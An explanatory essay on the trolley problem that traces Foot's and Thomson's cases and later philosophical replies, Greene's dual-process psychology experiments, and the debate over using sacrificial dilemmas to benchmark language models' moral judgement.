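# The Trolley Problem as a Test of Moral Judgement in People and AI Systems

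## The trolley cases and what they are used for

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when it is acceptable to kill one person to save several. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley, or tram, is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time, and someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people think it is acceptable to turn the trolley, but not for a surgeon to kill a healthy man and share out his organs among five dying patients, although in both cases one person dies and five live. The problem is to explain why these judgements differ, or to show that they should not. Philosophers have worked on it since 1967. Psychologists began running experiments with the stories around 2001, and AI researchers now put them to language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots.

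### Foot's tram driver

Older versions of the story include a questionnaire that Frank Chapman Sharp gave undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin in 1905, about a railway switchman whose own child was the one at risk. But the modern discussion begins with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot was a philosopher at Oxford, and Parliament legalised abortion in Britain that same year, as Edmonds notes in *Thought experiment 10* (2025). Arguments about abortion tend to stall on whether a fetus has the same rights as an adult. Foot wanted to separate that question from the question of what we may do to one person for the sake of others, so she looked for parallel conflicts among people already born.

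In one of these conflicts, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge finds the culprit for a certain crime. Nobody knows who committed it, and the judge can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) traces the example to an earlier article, published in 1957 by the Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey. Foot compared the judge with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only choose which of two narrow tracks to take. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track he chooses. Both the judge and the driver can act so that one person dies instead of five. Foot asked why we say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one workman, when most of us would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

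The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in 1976 and wrote the versions that most people now know. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Foot's version, the driver makes this choice. Thomson gave it first to a passenger and later, in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), to a bystander. She changed it because a driver who does nothing drives into five people, whereas a passenger or bystander who does nothing only fails to save them.

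The transplant case developed from a shorter example by Foot, in which doctors could save several patients by killing one person and making a serum from the body. In Thomson's 1985 version, a surgeon has five patients: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he answers, "Sorry. I deeply sympathize, but no." Thomson asks whether the surgeon may operate anyway.

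In the footbridge case, also Thomson's, the trolley is about to pass under a bridge and hit five people on the far side. The only thing heavy enough to stop it is a large man leaning over the railing, and a small shove would put him in its path. Psychologists use the term "sacrificial dilemmas" for stories in which harming one person would save a larger number.

Thomson wrote that everybody she had asked would let the driver turn the trolley, and that everybody would forbid the surgery and the shove. Yet the driver and the surgeon would each achieve "a net saving of four lives", so the number of deaths cannot explain the different verdicts. Lillehammer, who edited the 2023 essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, which shares its title with Thomson's article, points out that the puzzle arises only when two such cases are compared. Someone who says "save the five" has answered a single dilemma,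 even if it is painful. If the same person also says "do not operate", they need a reason that rules out the surgery without also ruling out the turn.

### Why philosophers invent cases

A story about a runaway tram deliberately leaves out nearly everything that real decisions contain. To find out whether light makes a plant grow, you would give two plants the same soil and water and change only the light. Foot treated her cases in much the same way. The judge differs from the tram driver in several respects, one being that he holds a public office and would be corrupting justice. Foot therefore replaced him with a private individual who kills an innocent person and passes the victim off as the criminal. We are still horrified, so the corruption of justice cannot fully explain our reaction.

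Invented cases also separate features that usually occur together. In real life, a planned death is more certain than one that is merely foreseen. Foot observed that the man on the track might find a foothold in the side of the tunnel and cling on, and that the driver would not then "leap off and brain him with a crowbar". The judge, however, needs his man dead and would have to find another way to kill him if the hanging failed. A person who condemns the judge might therefore be reacting to the greater certainty of the death or to the fact that the judge aims at it. Foot ruled out the first explanation by stipulating that the death was certain in both cases.

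In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) describes the general procedure as altering a situation until people's reaction changes, then looking for the detail that caused the change. LaCroix adds that trolley cases suit this purpose because people have fewer settled opinions about them than about abortion.

The cases being compared rarely differ in only one respect. Foot first compared the judge with a pilot choosing where to crash, but Lillehammer notes that the pilot, unlike the judge, would presumably die too. The switch and footbridge cases differ in at least two ways, because in the footbridge case the agent pushes the man and uses his body to stop the trolley.

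Thought experiments also differ somewhat from physical ones in their results. Whether a plant grows does not depend on what anyone expects, whereas the result of a thought experiment is somebody's reaction. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) describes a long disagreement about how much such results can teach us. Some philosophers hold that thought experiments are as informative as physical ones, and others that they draw out the consequences of our intuitions without showing whether the intuitions are true. LaCroix cautiously holds that the trolley cases support only a conditional claim: if you have certain reactions, then a particular principle explains them.

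Not everyone shares the judgement a case is meant to draw. Foot took it as obvious that doctors with a scarce drug should give it to five patients who each need a fifth of the supply rather than to one who needs all of it. Elizabeth Anscombe, her friend and colleague, replied in the same journal issue that she saw nothing wrong with giving it to the one. She thought none of the five had a claim to the drug that the one patient lacked.

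### The moral vocabulary

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, with everyone's well-being counting equally. If the only consequences are one death and five survivals, a utilitarian should approve of the surgeon as well as the driver. Utilitarians usually add that the surgeon's act would be wrong in a real hospital, because patients would stop coming if they feared being killed for their organs.

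Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they lead to a better result. A surgeon who cuts up a patient against his will wrongs that patient, however many others benefit. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher behind much of this tradition, wrote that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Adherents of duty-based ethics disagree about whether it forbids every killing in the trolley cases. The Kant scholar Paul Guyer thinks that Kant's principle requires turning the trolley, since respect for humanity means saving more people when it is impossible to save them all. Mahon thinks that the same principle prohibits turning it. Because of this disagreement, we can't reliably infer a person's moral theory from a single answer.

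According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to intend the same harm as a means. Catholic writers used the doctrine to permit a hysterectomy that would also cause the death of a fetus, but to forbid saving a woman in labour by crushing the child's skull. The doctrine does not excuse every harm that is merely foreseen. Foot describes merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil for profit, and gravediggers who hand out the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers want anyone to die, but the merchants are murderers too. The doctrine distinguishes the tram driver from the judge because the driver does not need the man to die and could be glad to see him escape, while the judge's plan fails unless his victim dies.

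Foot had once found this answer conclusive, but she explained in her 1967 paper why she gave it up. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. His death would be purely a side effect, so the doctrine gives no reason to treat it differently from the death of a patient who goes without a scarce drug. But Foot wrote that it surely is different, and that his relatives could presumably sue the hospital and win.

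Foot concluded that the difference between injuring people and failing to help them mattered more. Its starkest form is the distinction between killing and letting die. She thought there was something wrong with most of us for letting people in poor countries starve, but that it would be nonsense to equate this with sending them poisoned food. She called the duty not to injure a negative duty and the duty to give aid a positive one, and held that the negative duty is generally stricter. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge has to choose between injuring one man and failing to rescue five, so the stricter duty counts against the execution.

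Foot claimed only that "the size of the evil" need not always be our guide, not that numbers could never outweigh an injury. Thomson invented the passenger because Foot's explanation did not seem to fit him. Like the surgeon, he would be killing one person to avoid letting five die, yet it still seemed permissible for him to turn the trolley.

### What an answer is evidence of

A verdict is a person's answer to a case, without any reasons, such as "do not push" in the footbridge case. People have tried to learn three different things from verdicts.

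A philosopher can use a verdict on a trolley case as evidence about what is right. If "do not push" still seems correct on reflection, that counts against any principle that recommends pushing. A psychologist can use the same verdict as evidence about how people decide, whether or not it is correct. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* compares this to studying house-hunting. Researchers ask why a person gave a particular answer, as they might ask why someone picked an apartment over a house, and stop treating the answers as a "referendum" on philosophical principles. *Trolleyology* (2023), by the psychologist Joshua Greene, also describes the research as a way to "probe the moral mind". An examiner can use the verdict to assess how well whoever gave it judges moral questions.

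The disputed use of trolley cases is grading moral judgement. A philosopher can hold a verdict provisionally and a psychologist can study it without deciding whether it is right, but an examiner has to decide which verdict is correct. The examiner also has to assume that a good verdict is a sign of good moral judgement. Good moral judgement involves noticing what matters morally in a situation, weighing it for good reasons and reaching a defensible decision. The verdict is only the last step of this process, so two bystanders may give the same answer, that they would turn the trolley, one because he has thought about the people on each track and the other because he dislikes the man on the siding.

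In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) draw an analogy with maths. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their errors too, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so we wouldn't call it good at maths. They divide moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, explaining why they matter, combining those reasons into a judgement, and recognising what further information is needed. A trolley case gives little opportunity to show the first and last of these abilities, because its author has already listed what matters and fixed what will happen.

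The issue has become a practical one because people now ask language models, programs that have learnt from vast amounts of text how to respond to what users write, for moral advice. Some of these models also act on their users' behalf. Researchers compare models using benchmarks. LaCroix adopts a definition of a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric, meaning a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. The items on a trolley benchmark are dilemmas, and a model usually scores well if its verdicts match the ground truth, which is the set of answers the designers count as correct. These are often the answers that most human respondents gave. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models and found that all but one tested verdicts, while fewer than half asked for a justification.

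The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote a *Nature* article on the subject with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," May told the UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news service.

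Each of the three uses has defenders and critics. In philosophy, Thomson and Frances Kamm have argued that comparing cases closely can reveal the principles that govern killing and saving, while Barbara Fried complains of the trolley problem's "intellectual hegemony" over recent moral philosophy. In psychology, Lillehammer's collection includes both Greene, who thinks the dilemmas have exposed moral intuitions that fail under scrutiny, and Guy Kahane and Jim Everett, who think the field relies too heavily on the dilemmas and wrongly describes some of the answers as utilitarian.

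The disagreement over AI is wider. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures moral judgement by closeness to human preferences, and finds that larger models come closer. The preferences come from the Moral Machine, an online game that collected nearly 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. LaCroix argues that using dilemmas to validate a machine's ethics is a category mistake, because a dilemma has no right answer by design and agreement with a survey shows only agreement with the people who took it. Kilov and colleagues, like May, think that moral competence in a machine is worth testing for, but they want tests to use unfamiliar cases and grade the reasoning. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of 90 dilemmas, some of them trolley cases, instead tests whether a model can change its decisions when the tester changes the order of moral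 priorities.

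## Philosophers' use: comparing cases to test principles

To test a moral principle, a philosopher looks for a case where it gives a result people can't accept, then for a better principle that fits both the new case and the old ones. The trolley cases became standard tests of this kind through Thomson's *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976), which opens with a case comparison that Thomson thought proved nothing.

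Alfred hates his wife, wants her dead and kills her by putting cleaning fluid in her coffee. Bert also hates his wife and wants her dead. Bert's wife puts cleaning fluid in her own coffee, thinking it is cream. Bert happens to have the antidote, but he doesn't give it to her. Bert seems just as bad as Alfred. Since the stories are otherwise as alike as possible, some philosophers concluded that killing is no worse than letting die.

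Thomson rejected the inference from one pair of equally bad acts to the claim that killing is no worse than letting die. She gave a parallel example in which one woman cuts off a man's head to kill him, and another punches a man on the nose to kill him, knowing that he has a medical condition that will make the punch fatal. The second woman is as bad as the first, but it doesn't follow that cutting off heads is no worse than punching noses. The course handout *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022) explains that people who think killing is worse than letting die need not think so about every matched pair, so one equal pair doesn't refute them.

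James Rachels published a well-known argument of this kind in 1975, about a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath and another who finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives several replies. Shelly Kagan objected that the argument assumes each moral factor adds the same amount wherever it appears. If a factor can matter more in some settings than in others, we can learn little about other cases from a pair in which it makes no difference. Warren Quinn separated how bad an act is from how much it takes to justify it. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home without permission, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, killing might be harder to justify than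 letting die, even if Rachels's two men, who have no justification, are equally bad.

### Edward, David, Frank and George

Thomson then set out her own cases, in which Edward is the driver of the trolley and David is the transplant surgeon. She agreed with Foot that Edward may turn the trolley and that David may not operate, although she thought Edward was not required to turn it. Foot's explanation was that only David has to weigh a negative duty against a positive one.

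The case of Frank, the passenger, is a problem for this explanation. The driver has just shouted that the brakes have failed, and has died of the shock. If Frank does nothing, he kills nobody and "at worst lets the trolley kill the five" (quoted in Mahon). Under Foot's principles, then, Frank may not turn the trolley, just as David may not operate. But Thomson thought that anyone who says Edward may turn the trolley would say Frank may too.

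Her argument depends on how we describe Frank's inaction. Stephen Butterfill points out in *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* that if refraining from turning the trolley is itself an action that harms the five, Frank is choosing between harming one and harming five, and his case no longer counts against Foot. Butterfill also notes that Foot had said there might be other principles than those she discussed. So even if Thomson describes Frank correctly, Foot could still be right that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help, though she would need something more to explain why Frank may turn the trolley.

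George, the man on the footbridge, also has a choice between killing one and letting five die. Thomson judged that he may not push the large man, so she had to find what George and David have in common that Edward and Frank lack. At first she suggested that Edward and Frank deflect an existing threat from a larger group to a smaller one, while David would subject someone to a different threat. Two further cases, both about presidents, illustrate the contrast. Harry can save New York from a nuclear missile only by deflecting it onto the smaller city of Worcester, and Irving can do so only by launching one of his own missiles at Worcester. Thomson thought most people would feel that Harry may act but Irving may not.

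This first suggestion does not fit George's case well, because the trolley that would kill the large man is the same one that was heading for the five. Thomson's final version covers his case. She proposed that when someone redistributes a threat, what matters is whether he does so "by doing something to it" or by doing something to a person. The table compares her proposal with Foot's distinction on the four cases.

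| Agent | If he acts | If he does nothing | Foot's distinction | Thomson's 1976 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward, driver | Kills one | Kills five | May turn the trolley | May turn it, since he acts on the trolley |
| David, surgeon | Kills one | Lets five die | May not operate | May not operate, since he acts on the healthy man |
| Frank, passenger | Kills one | Lets five die | May not turn the trolley | May turn it, since he acts on the trolley |
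| George, on the footbridge | Kills one | Lets five die | May not push | May not push, since he acts on the large man |

Foot and Thomson disagree only about Frank. Thomson defended her proposal by asking what the one person could complain about in each case. She argued that a speeding trolley is a bad thing that somebody is going to get, and that it is better for one person to get it than five. If the person on the side track has no stronger claim to be spared than the others, he can't complain when Frank does something to the trolley to improve the distribution. The large man can complain, because George does something to him rather than to the trolley. David's victim can also complain that David would be giving away organs that belong to him.

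Thomson introduced the condition about claims with a case that involves a good thing instead of a bad one. A "Health-Pebble", a stone that cures illness, is drifting towards a sick man who needs all of it, and a swimmer could send it towards five people who need only a fifth each. She thought this was permissible only if the one had no greater claim to the stone than the five. Claims can also change the verdict on the trolley. In one variant, the five are track workers who have accepted the danger in return for higher pay, and the one is a hospital patient eating his lunch on a disused track because the mayor has invited him there and promised that no trolley will come. Thomson thought it would be wrong to turn the trolley onto him. In another variant, the one is a schoolboy who has climbed the fence and ignored the warning signs. Thomson thought the trolley must be turned in that case, though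 she acknowledged that she risked "seeming hardhearted about schoolboys".

The numbers are the same in all these versions, and so is the physical act of turning the trolley. Thomson concluded that the cases "have to be looked at individually", and that nobody could settle abortion, euthanasia or the allocation of scarce medical resources by mechanically applying the thesis that killing is worse than letting die. She did not reject the thesis. She suspected that Foot was right that negative duties are stricter, but thought philosophers couldn't decide this until they better understood what those duties amount to.

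### The bystander and the loop

In 1985, Thomson wrote that she had been "blundering around in the dark" in her 1976 paper. Her 1985 paper replaces the passenger with a bystander who has been strolling beside the track and is next to a switch. She admitted that the driver has a responsibility for safety that the bystander lacks, but she felt that the bystander may still turn the trolley.

She first considered an explanation taken from Kant, that the surgeon uses his victim and the bystander does not. She made this idea more precise by asking whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The surgeon could not, because he would have no organs to transplant without the young man, but the bystander could still turn the trolley onto the side track.

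In Thomson's loop variant, the side track curves round and rejoins the main one, so a trolley sent along it would hit the five from the other direction if nothing stopped it. The man on the side track is large enough for his body to stop it. Without him, turning the trolley would save nobody, so the bystander needs him just as the surgeon needs the young man.

Thomson acknowledged that some people feel more uneasy about turning the trolley here. But she couldn't believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference, so she concluded that the bystander may still turn the trolley. If she is right, needing the victim can't be what makes the surgery wrong.

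A defender of the Kantian explanation can reply that the extra track changes the bystander's plan, which can now succeed only if the trolley hits the workman. The loop case refutes the explanation only for someone who shares Thomson's verdict on that case. Liezl van Zyl, whose chapter Lillehammer summarises, accepts the verdict but explains it by the agent's attitude. On her account, a bystander can turn the trolley without viewing the workman as an object or a means, even when his death is causally necessary.

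Foot's hospital gas case gave Thomson a second reason to think the Kantian explanation was too simple. Making the gas doesn't use the sixth patient, yet it seems as impermissible as the surgery.

Under her new proposal, the agent may kill the one to save the five if he makes the very thing that threatens the five threaten the one instead, and if the means he uses to do so don't themselves infringe any serious right of the one's. She called this a "distributive exemption" from the usual ban on killing. To test the first condition, she imagined that a ceiling is about to fall on five patients, and that pumping up its support will release lethal fumes into another patient's room. We may not pump, because the fumes are a new threat. But if fumes from a neighbouring building are already drifting towards the five, we may deflect them towards the one.

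The footbridge case meets the first condition, because the push makes the same trolley threaten the large man instead of the five. It fails the second because pushing someone off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unharmed. Turning a trolley onto a track, by contrast, wrongs nobody if the trolley happens to miss the man standing there.

Thomson then looked for counterexamples to her own rule. In one case, the large man is leaning on a low handrail, and you need only wobble it to make him fall. Wobbling a handrail infringes nobody's rights, so the rule seems to permit something as bad as a push. She answered that the means include everything you must do by wobbling the handrail for the trolley to threaten him, and that this covers toppling him off the bridge. In another case, the bystander can throw the switch only with a nail file that belongs to the man on the side track, so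 he has to infringe a property right. Thomson was unsure whether he may do so, but others told her that he clearly could, so she weakened the rule by limiting its second condition to "stringent" rights.

She also tried making the surgeon responsible for his patients' condition. In this version, he poisoned all five to inherit their money and has now repented. If he lets them die, he will have killed five people, which is worse than killing one. Even so, he must not cut up the young man. Thomson concluded that ranking acts from bad to worse doesn't settle what an agent may do. The surgeon has to choose among the acts open to him now, and he can't kill an innocent man to improve his own moral record.

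Other philosophers challenged the rule with new cases or questioned its conditions. Berker's seminar handout *Case Study 2* (2007) cites an example of Frances Kamm's in which the five are sitting on a large turntable. The trolley can't be turned, but we can push the turntable out of its way, and the turntable will then crush a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, although the turntable is a new threat rather than the one heading for the five. Mahon asks what difference the second condition makes to the man on the side track. Someone who turns the trolley doesn't infringe his right not to be pushed, but does infringe his right not to be killed, and Mahon can't see why the right not to be pushed should matter more.

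Thomson had anticipated part of this criticism. She thought the bystander probably infringes the workman's right to life and wrongs him, though permissibly, and she admitted that it wasn't clear to her why only redirecting threats should be exempt. Her main evidence for the exemption was that it allowed what seemed permissible and ruled out what didn't. A rule can do that without explaining why the distinction it draws should matter.

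### Kamm's wider problem

Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, argued that the trolley problem extends beyond any one pair of cases. Many people who reject utilitarianism accept a side constraint, which is a limit on harming people who threaten nobody that takes priority over producing a greater good. If turning the trolley onto someone is permissible, the constraint can't be a simple ban on killing one person to save others. For Kamm, the trolley problem is to work out what the constraint does forbid, whether the threat is a trolley, a flood or a missile.

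She defends the artificiality of the cases by comparing them to scientific experiments. The cases are designed so that one theory permits an act and its rival forbids it. Looking for a safer alternative would be sensible in a real emergency, but it would spoil the test.

One of Kamm's cases shows that Foot's principle permits too much. The driver is still aboard the trolley and can stop it only by pressing a button that tips a large man off a bridge into its path. He will kill five if he doesn't press it and one if he does, so by Foot's reasoning about the driver, he should press it. Kamm judges pressing it to be as impermissible as the transplant. Because the driver only presses a button, the case also rules out the suggestion that pushing the large man is wrong only because it is "up close and personal".

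In another case, the driver has been thrown from the trolley and has landed beside a switch. He started the trolley, so if it hits the five he will have killed them, but at the moment of choice he would only be letting them die. Kamm thinks he may turn the trolley. Her two driver cases suggest that we need to ask both who is responsible for the threat and how the one person would be killed. Foot dealt mainly with the first question.

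### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson withdrew the verdict on which her earlier papers had depended. She had come to agree with her graduate student Alex Friedman that the bystander is not permitted to turn the trolley. Friedman had examined the proposed solutions to the trolley problem, including hers, and found that none worked. He suggested that they failed because, if turning the trolley is impermissible, there is nothing to solve.

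Her argument uses another new case, in which the bystander can turn the trolley to the right, killing a workman, or to the left, killing himself. He can also do nothing and let the five die. Thomson held that someone who wants to do a good deed, and can make the necessary sacrifice himself, may not force it on somebody else. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2012) quotes her comparison with a person who wants to send money to Oxfam and could afford to, but steals the donation from someone else because he doesn't feel like paying. Turning the trolley onto the workman would be much worse, since the workman would lose his life. Morality doesn't require the bystander to kill himself either, so he may let the five die.

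Thomson then removed the left-hand track, which restores the ordinary switch case. She argued that a bystander who wouldn't have sacrificed himself can't "decently regard himself as entitled" to sacrifice the workman, and that very few of us would have sacrificed ourselves. An Oxford University Press summary for students presents this step as a simple inference that if turning the trolley onto the workman is wrong when there are three options, it should be wrong when there are two. But the Oxfam donor is at fault partly because he could have used his own money, whereas the ordinary bystander can't sacrifice himself, so Thomson has to rely on what he would have done if he could. She had to treat separately the rare person who would have chosen the left-hand track.

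In 2009, William FitzPatrick questioned the comparison with theft. As Woollard and colleagues report, he argued that we already know stealing is wrong except in exceptional circumstances, and that a thief's wish to keep his own money isn't one of them. The trolley case is exceptional, which is why philosophers have argued about it for so long. He added that morality can't require us to give up our own lives, but that this doesn't weaken the reasons for reducing the number of deaths. So it must sometimes be permissible to sacrifice others when we wouldn't sacrifice ourselves.

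FitzPatrick's reply weakens the analogy, but it doesn't by itself show that the bystander may turn the trolley, because there is also a strong reason to save five in the transplant case. His later chapter in Lillehammer's collection tries to supply the missing argument with an account of reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public spaces.

In *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, Graham also argues that Thomson's reversal was a mistake, and he offers his own solution. Helen Frowe argues that the bystander must turn the trolley, because people have a duty to prevent harm when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable burden. In Lillehammer's collection, Graham finds that premise implausible and argues that the bystander may also leave the switch alone. Some specialists therefore hold that the bystander must turn the trolley, others that he may, and others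 that he must not.

If Thomson was right in 2008, Frank's case and the bystander's no longer count against Foot. Kamm's case of the driver with the button still does, because the driver would otherwise kill the five himself. Thomson also saw a need to explain why so many people find it obvious that the bystander may act. And she still had no convincing account of why negative duties should weigh more than positive ones, a gap she called "among the most pressing in all of moral theory".

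The opposite verdict, that the bystander may turn the trolley, also wouldn't show that killing and letting die are morally equal. Derek Parfit used the case to argue that we have no reason against redirecting a threat just because it is heading for one group and not another. Woollard and colleagues describe Kamm's answer, which puts five people on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, it wouldn't matter whether the bystander turned the trolley. But he clearly must leave it alone. So when he may turn it from five people to one, he may do so even though killing is harder to justify than letting die.

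### What counts as doing it well

The main skill in comparing two cases is seeing which difference between them matters, then defending a principle that fits the other cases too. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Thomson, ‘Killing, letting die, and the Trolley Problem’*, a sheet of seminar questions, asks students whether the argument about Alfred and Bert is a bad one, what the "relevant likeness" is between George's push and David's surgery, and why a solution is so hard to find. The exercise starts from the judgement that George may not push, so repeating that judgement would not answer the questions.

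A single verdict doesn't show either part of the skill. A utilitarian would agree with Thomson's 1985 verdict on the bystander case. We would have to ask about the transplant case to tell the two apart. We would also have to ask about the loop, handrail and turntable cases to learn whether either person had a defensible principle.

Thomson said in 1985 that the bystander may turn the trolley and in 2008 that he may not. Anyone who graded her on that verdict would have to mark her wrong once, whichever answer they favoured, although she reasoned with the same care both times. It would be odd to conclude that she had lost or gained the ability to make moral judgements in between.

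The method also works better when philosophers are willing to give up a principle or a verdict on a case. Thomson dropped the idea that the surgeon acts wrongly because he uses his victim when it didn't fit her verdict on the loop. Later she kept the principle that negative duties are stricter than positive ones and dropped her verdict on the bystander. No formula determines which to give up, so a philosopher has to judge whether the principle or the reaction to the case is better supported.

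### Whose intuitions are these?

This procedure may only organise the philosopher's own reactions. An appendix to Berker's handout lists the phrases Foot and Thomson use to report their judgements, including "my intuition tells me that", "my own feeling is" and "it really does seem right to think". Thomson also cited the people she had asked, who didn't always agree with her. She thought it plain that the mayor may not turn the trolley onto the patient he invited to lunch, and was greatly surprised to find that some people think he may.

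Butterfill separates two questions that the worry conflates: the normative question of why Edward may turn the trolley but David may not operate, and the psychological question of what leads people to judge so. On Butterfill's reading, Foot begins with the psychological question and uses the answer to work towards ethical principles, while Thomson is concerned only with the normative one. Her premises are that there is a morally relevant difference between David and Edward but none between Edward and Frank. These are claims about what the agents may do, so the fact that she happened to believe them is no objection to them. Butterfill takes her remarks about how things seem to her to mean that she expects readers to find the premises obvious.

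This answers the charge that Thomson was only describing her own mind, but it doesn't explain why anyone else should accept her premises. Butterfill had always assumed that it makes no ethical difference whether an agent redistributes a threat by acting on the threat or on a person. Someone who shares this assumption has to decide whether it is less secure than the judgements about cases that are supposed to overturn it. Butterfill's only reason for accepting either the assumption or the judgements is that they seem obvious, so he can't use Thomson's method to reach her conclusion.

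The method works better when a comparison challenges the judgements of the person who made it. Friedman's argument and the case with three options led Thomson to give up a judgement that she had held for decades and that most of her readers shared. This suggests that she was doing more than arranging her intuitions. But the new case could persuade her only by producing another intuition, about the person who steals for Oxfam.

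Butterfill argues that psychology could bear on Thomson's argument at this point, even though she never appealed to it. An experiment can't show that David may operate, but it could show that people's confidence in a premise comes from something unrelated to whether the premise is true. This possibility is worth taking seriously partly because, in experiments, changing the order of the cases changed philosophers' own verdicts. If such a finding left the grounds for the premise weaker than the reader's reasons for doubting the principle, the reader should no longer accept the principle on the basis of Thomson's argument.

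## Psychologists' use: dilemmas as controlled experiments

Most people would turn the trolley and would not push the large man, yet hardly anyone can state a principle that justifies both answers. Psychologists ask how so many people arrive at the same pair of answers without such a principle. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death upsets us more than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this emotional reaction leads us to reject the push.

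### Dilemmas in the scanner

The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, tested the idea with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow that follow brain activity. Greene (2009) explains in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that the signal is too noisy for comparing just two stories. The team therefore needed one set of stories like the footbridge case and another like the switch case, and had to guess which features made the two cases feel so different.

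The researchers classed a dilemma as "personal" if the proposed act would seriously injure a particular person or group by some means other than deflecting an existing threat. The personal dilemmas included the footbridge case, the transplant case and a story about throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. All other moral dilemmas counted as "impersonal", including the switch case and a story about keeping the money from a lost wallet. The researchers also included some decisions with no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or train, for a total of 60 stories.

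Nine undergraduates took part in each of two experiments. They read the stories in the scanner and pressed a button to judge each proposed act "appropriate" or "inappropriate". During the personal dilemmas, they showed more activity in several areas that earlier studies had linked with emotion. They showed less activity in areas linked with working memory, which keeps information in mind during a task, although one of these results did not appear again in the second experiment.

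The second experiment also timed the answers. Greene and colleagues compared judging the dilemmas to the Stroop task, in which people have to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" appears in green. People are slow to answer because they read the word automatically and have to overcome that response. Similarly, someone who approves of pushing the man should be slow because he has to overcome his revulsion. Participants did take longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, but their times did not differ significantly for the other stories.

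The team called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They proposed a cause for people's judgements but did not claim that any were right. Greene has since argued that the utilitarian judgements are better supported.

### The dual-process theory

Greene and his collaborators developed this idea into the dual-process theory of moral judgement, which holds that two kinds of mental process compete in sacrificial dilemmas. Automatic emotional responses lead people to refuse the harm, while controlled reasoning, which takes effort and attention, leads them to accept it to save more people. The emotional response is strong in the footbridge case, so people usually refuse. It is weaker in the switch case, so they follow the reasoning about numbers.

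Psychologists call a refusal a deontological response and an acceptance a utilitarian response. These labels describe the answer, not the moral theory of the person who gives it.

*The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene et al., 2004) looked more closely at difficult personal dilemmas. When participants accepted the harm, they showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area researchers associate with cognitive control.

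The timing evidence turned out to be wrong. In 2009, McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed the 2001 data and found that some of the personal "dilemmas" described a harm with no compelling benefit. Participants condemned these acts quickly, which lowered the average time for refusals. In the stories with a real conflict, like the footbridge case, refusals were no faster than acceptances. Greene called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work" and accepted that the original effect was an artefact.

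But Greene argued that the theory had better evidence by then. In a 2008 experiment, his team gave people difficult personal dilemmas while a second task occupied their attention. The second task slowed decisions to accept the harmful action but not decisions to refuse it, as we would expect if only acceptance depends on controlled reasoning. Another group had found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion, gave about five times as many utilitarian responses as the comparison group. Greene also pointed out that the theory doesn't depend on his definition of "personal". Emotion could explain why people refuse to push the man even if Greene had misidentified the feature that provokes it.

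The brain scans are harder to interpret, because researchers have to infer a mental process from activity in an area that may be involved in several. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) pooled 50 brain-imaging articles, 22 of them on dilemmas. Compared with simpler moral judgements, dilemmas produced more consistent activity around the temporoparietal junction, which Fu and colleagues link with working out what other people think. In 2001, Greene's team had treated activity in part of this region, Brodmann area 39, as a sign of emotion. Some of that activity may therefore have come from participants thinking about the minds of the people in the stories. Fu and colleagues did not compare acceptances with refusals, so their results don't test the dual-process theory directly.

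### Faults in the early stories

Most later experiments reused the 2001 stories. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) objected in *Moral judgment reloaded* that nobody had validated them. Validating dilemmas means checking that the stories differ in the ways the researchers intend and that those differences affect people's answers. Without this check, a researcher may attribute an effect to personal force when careless wording caused it.

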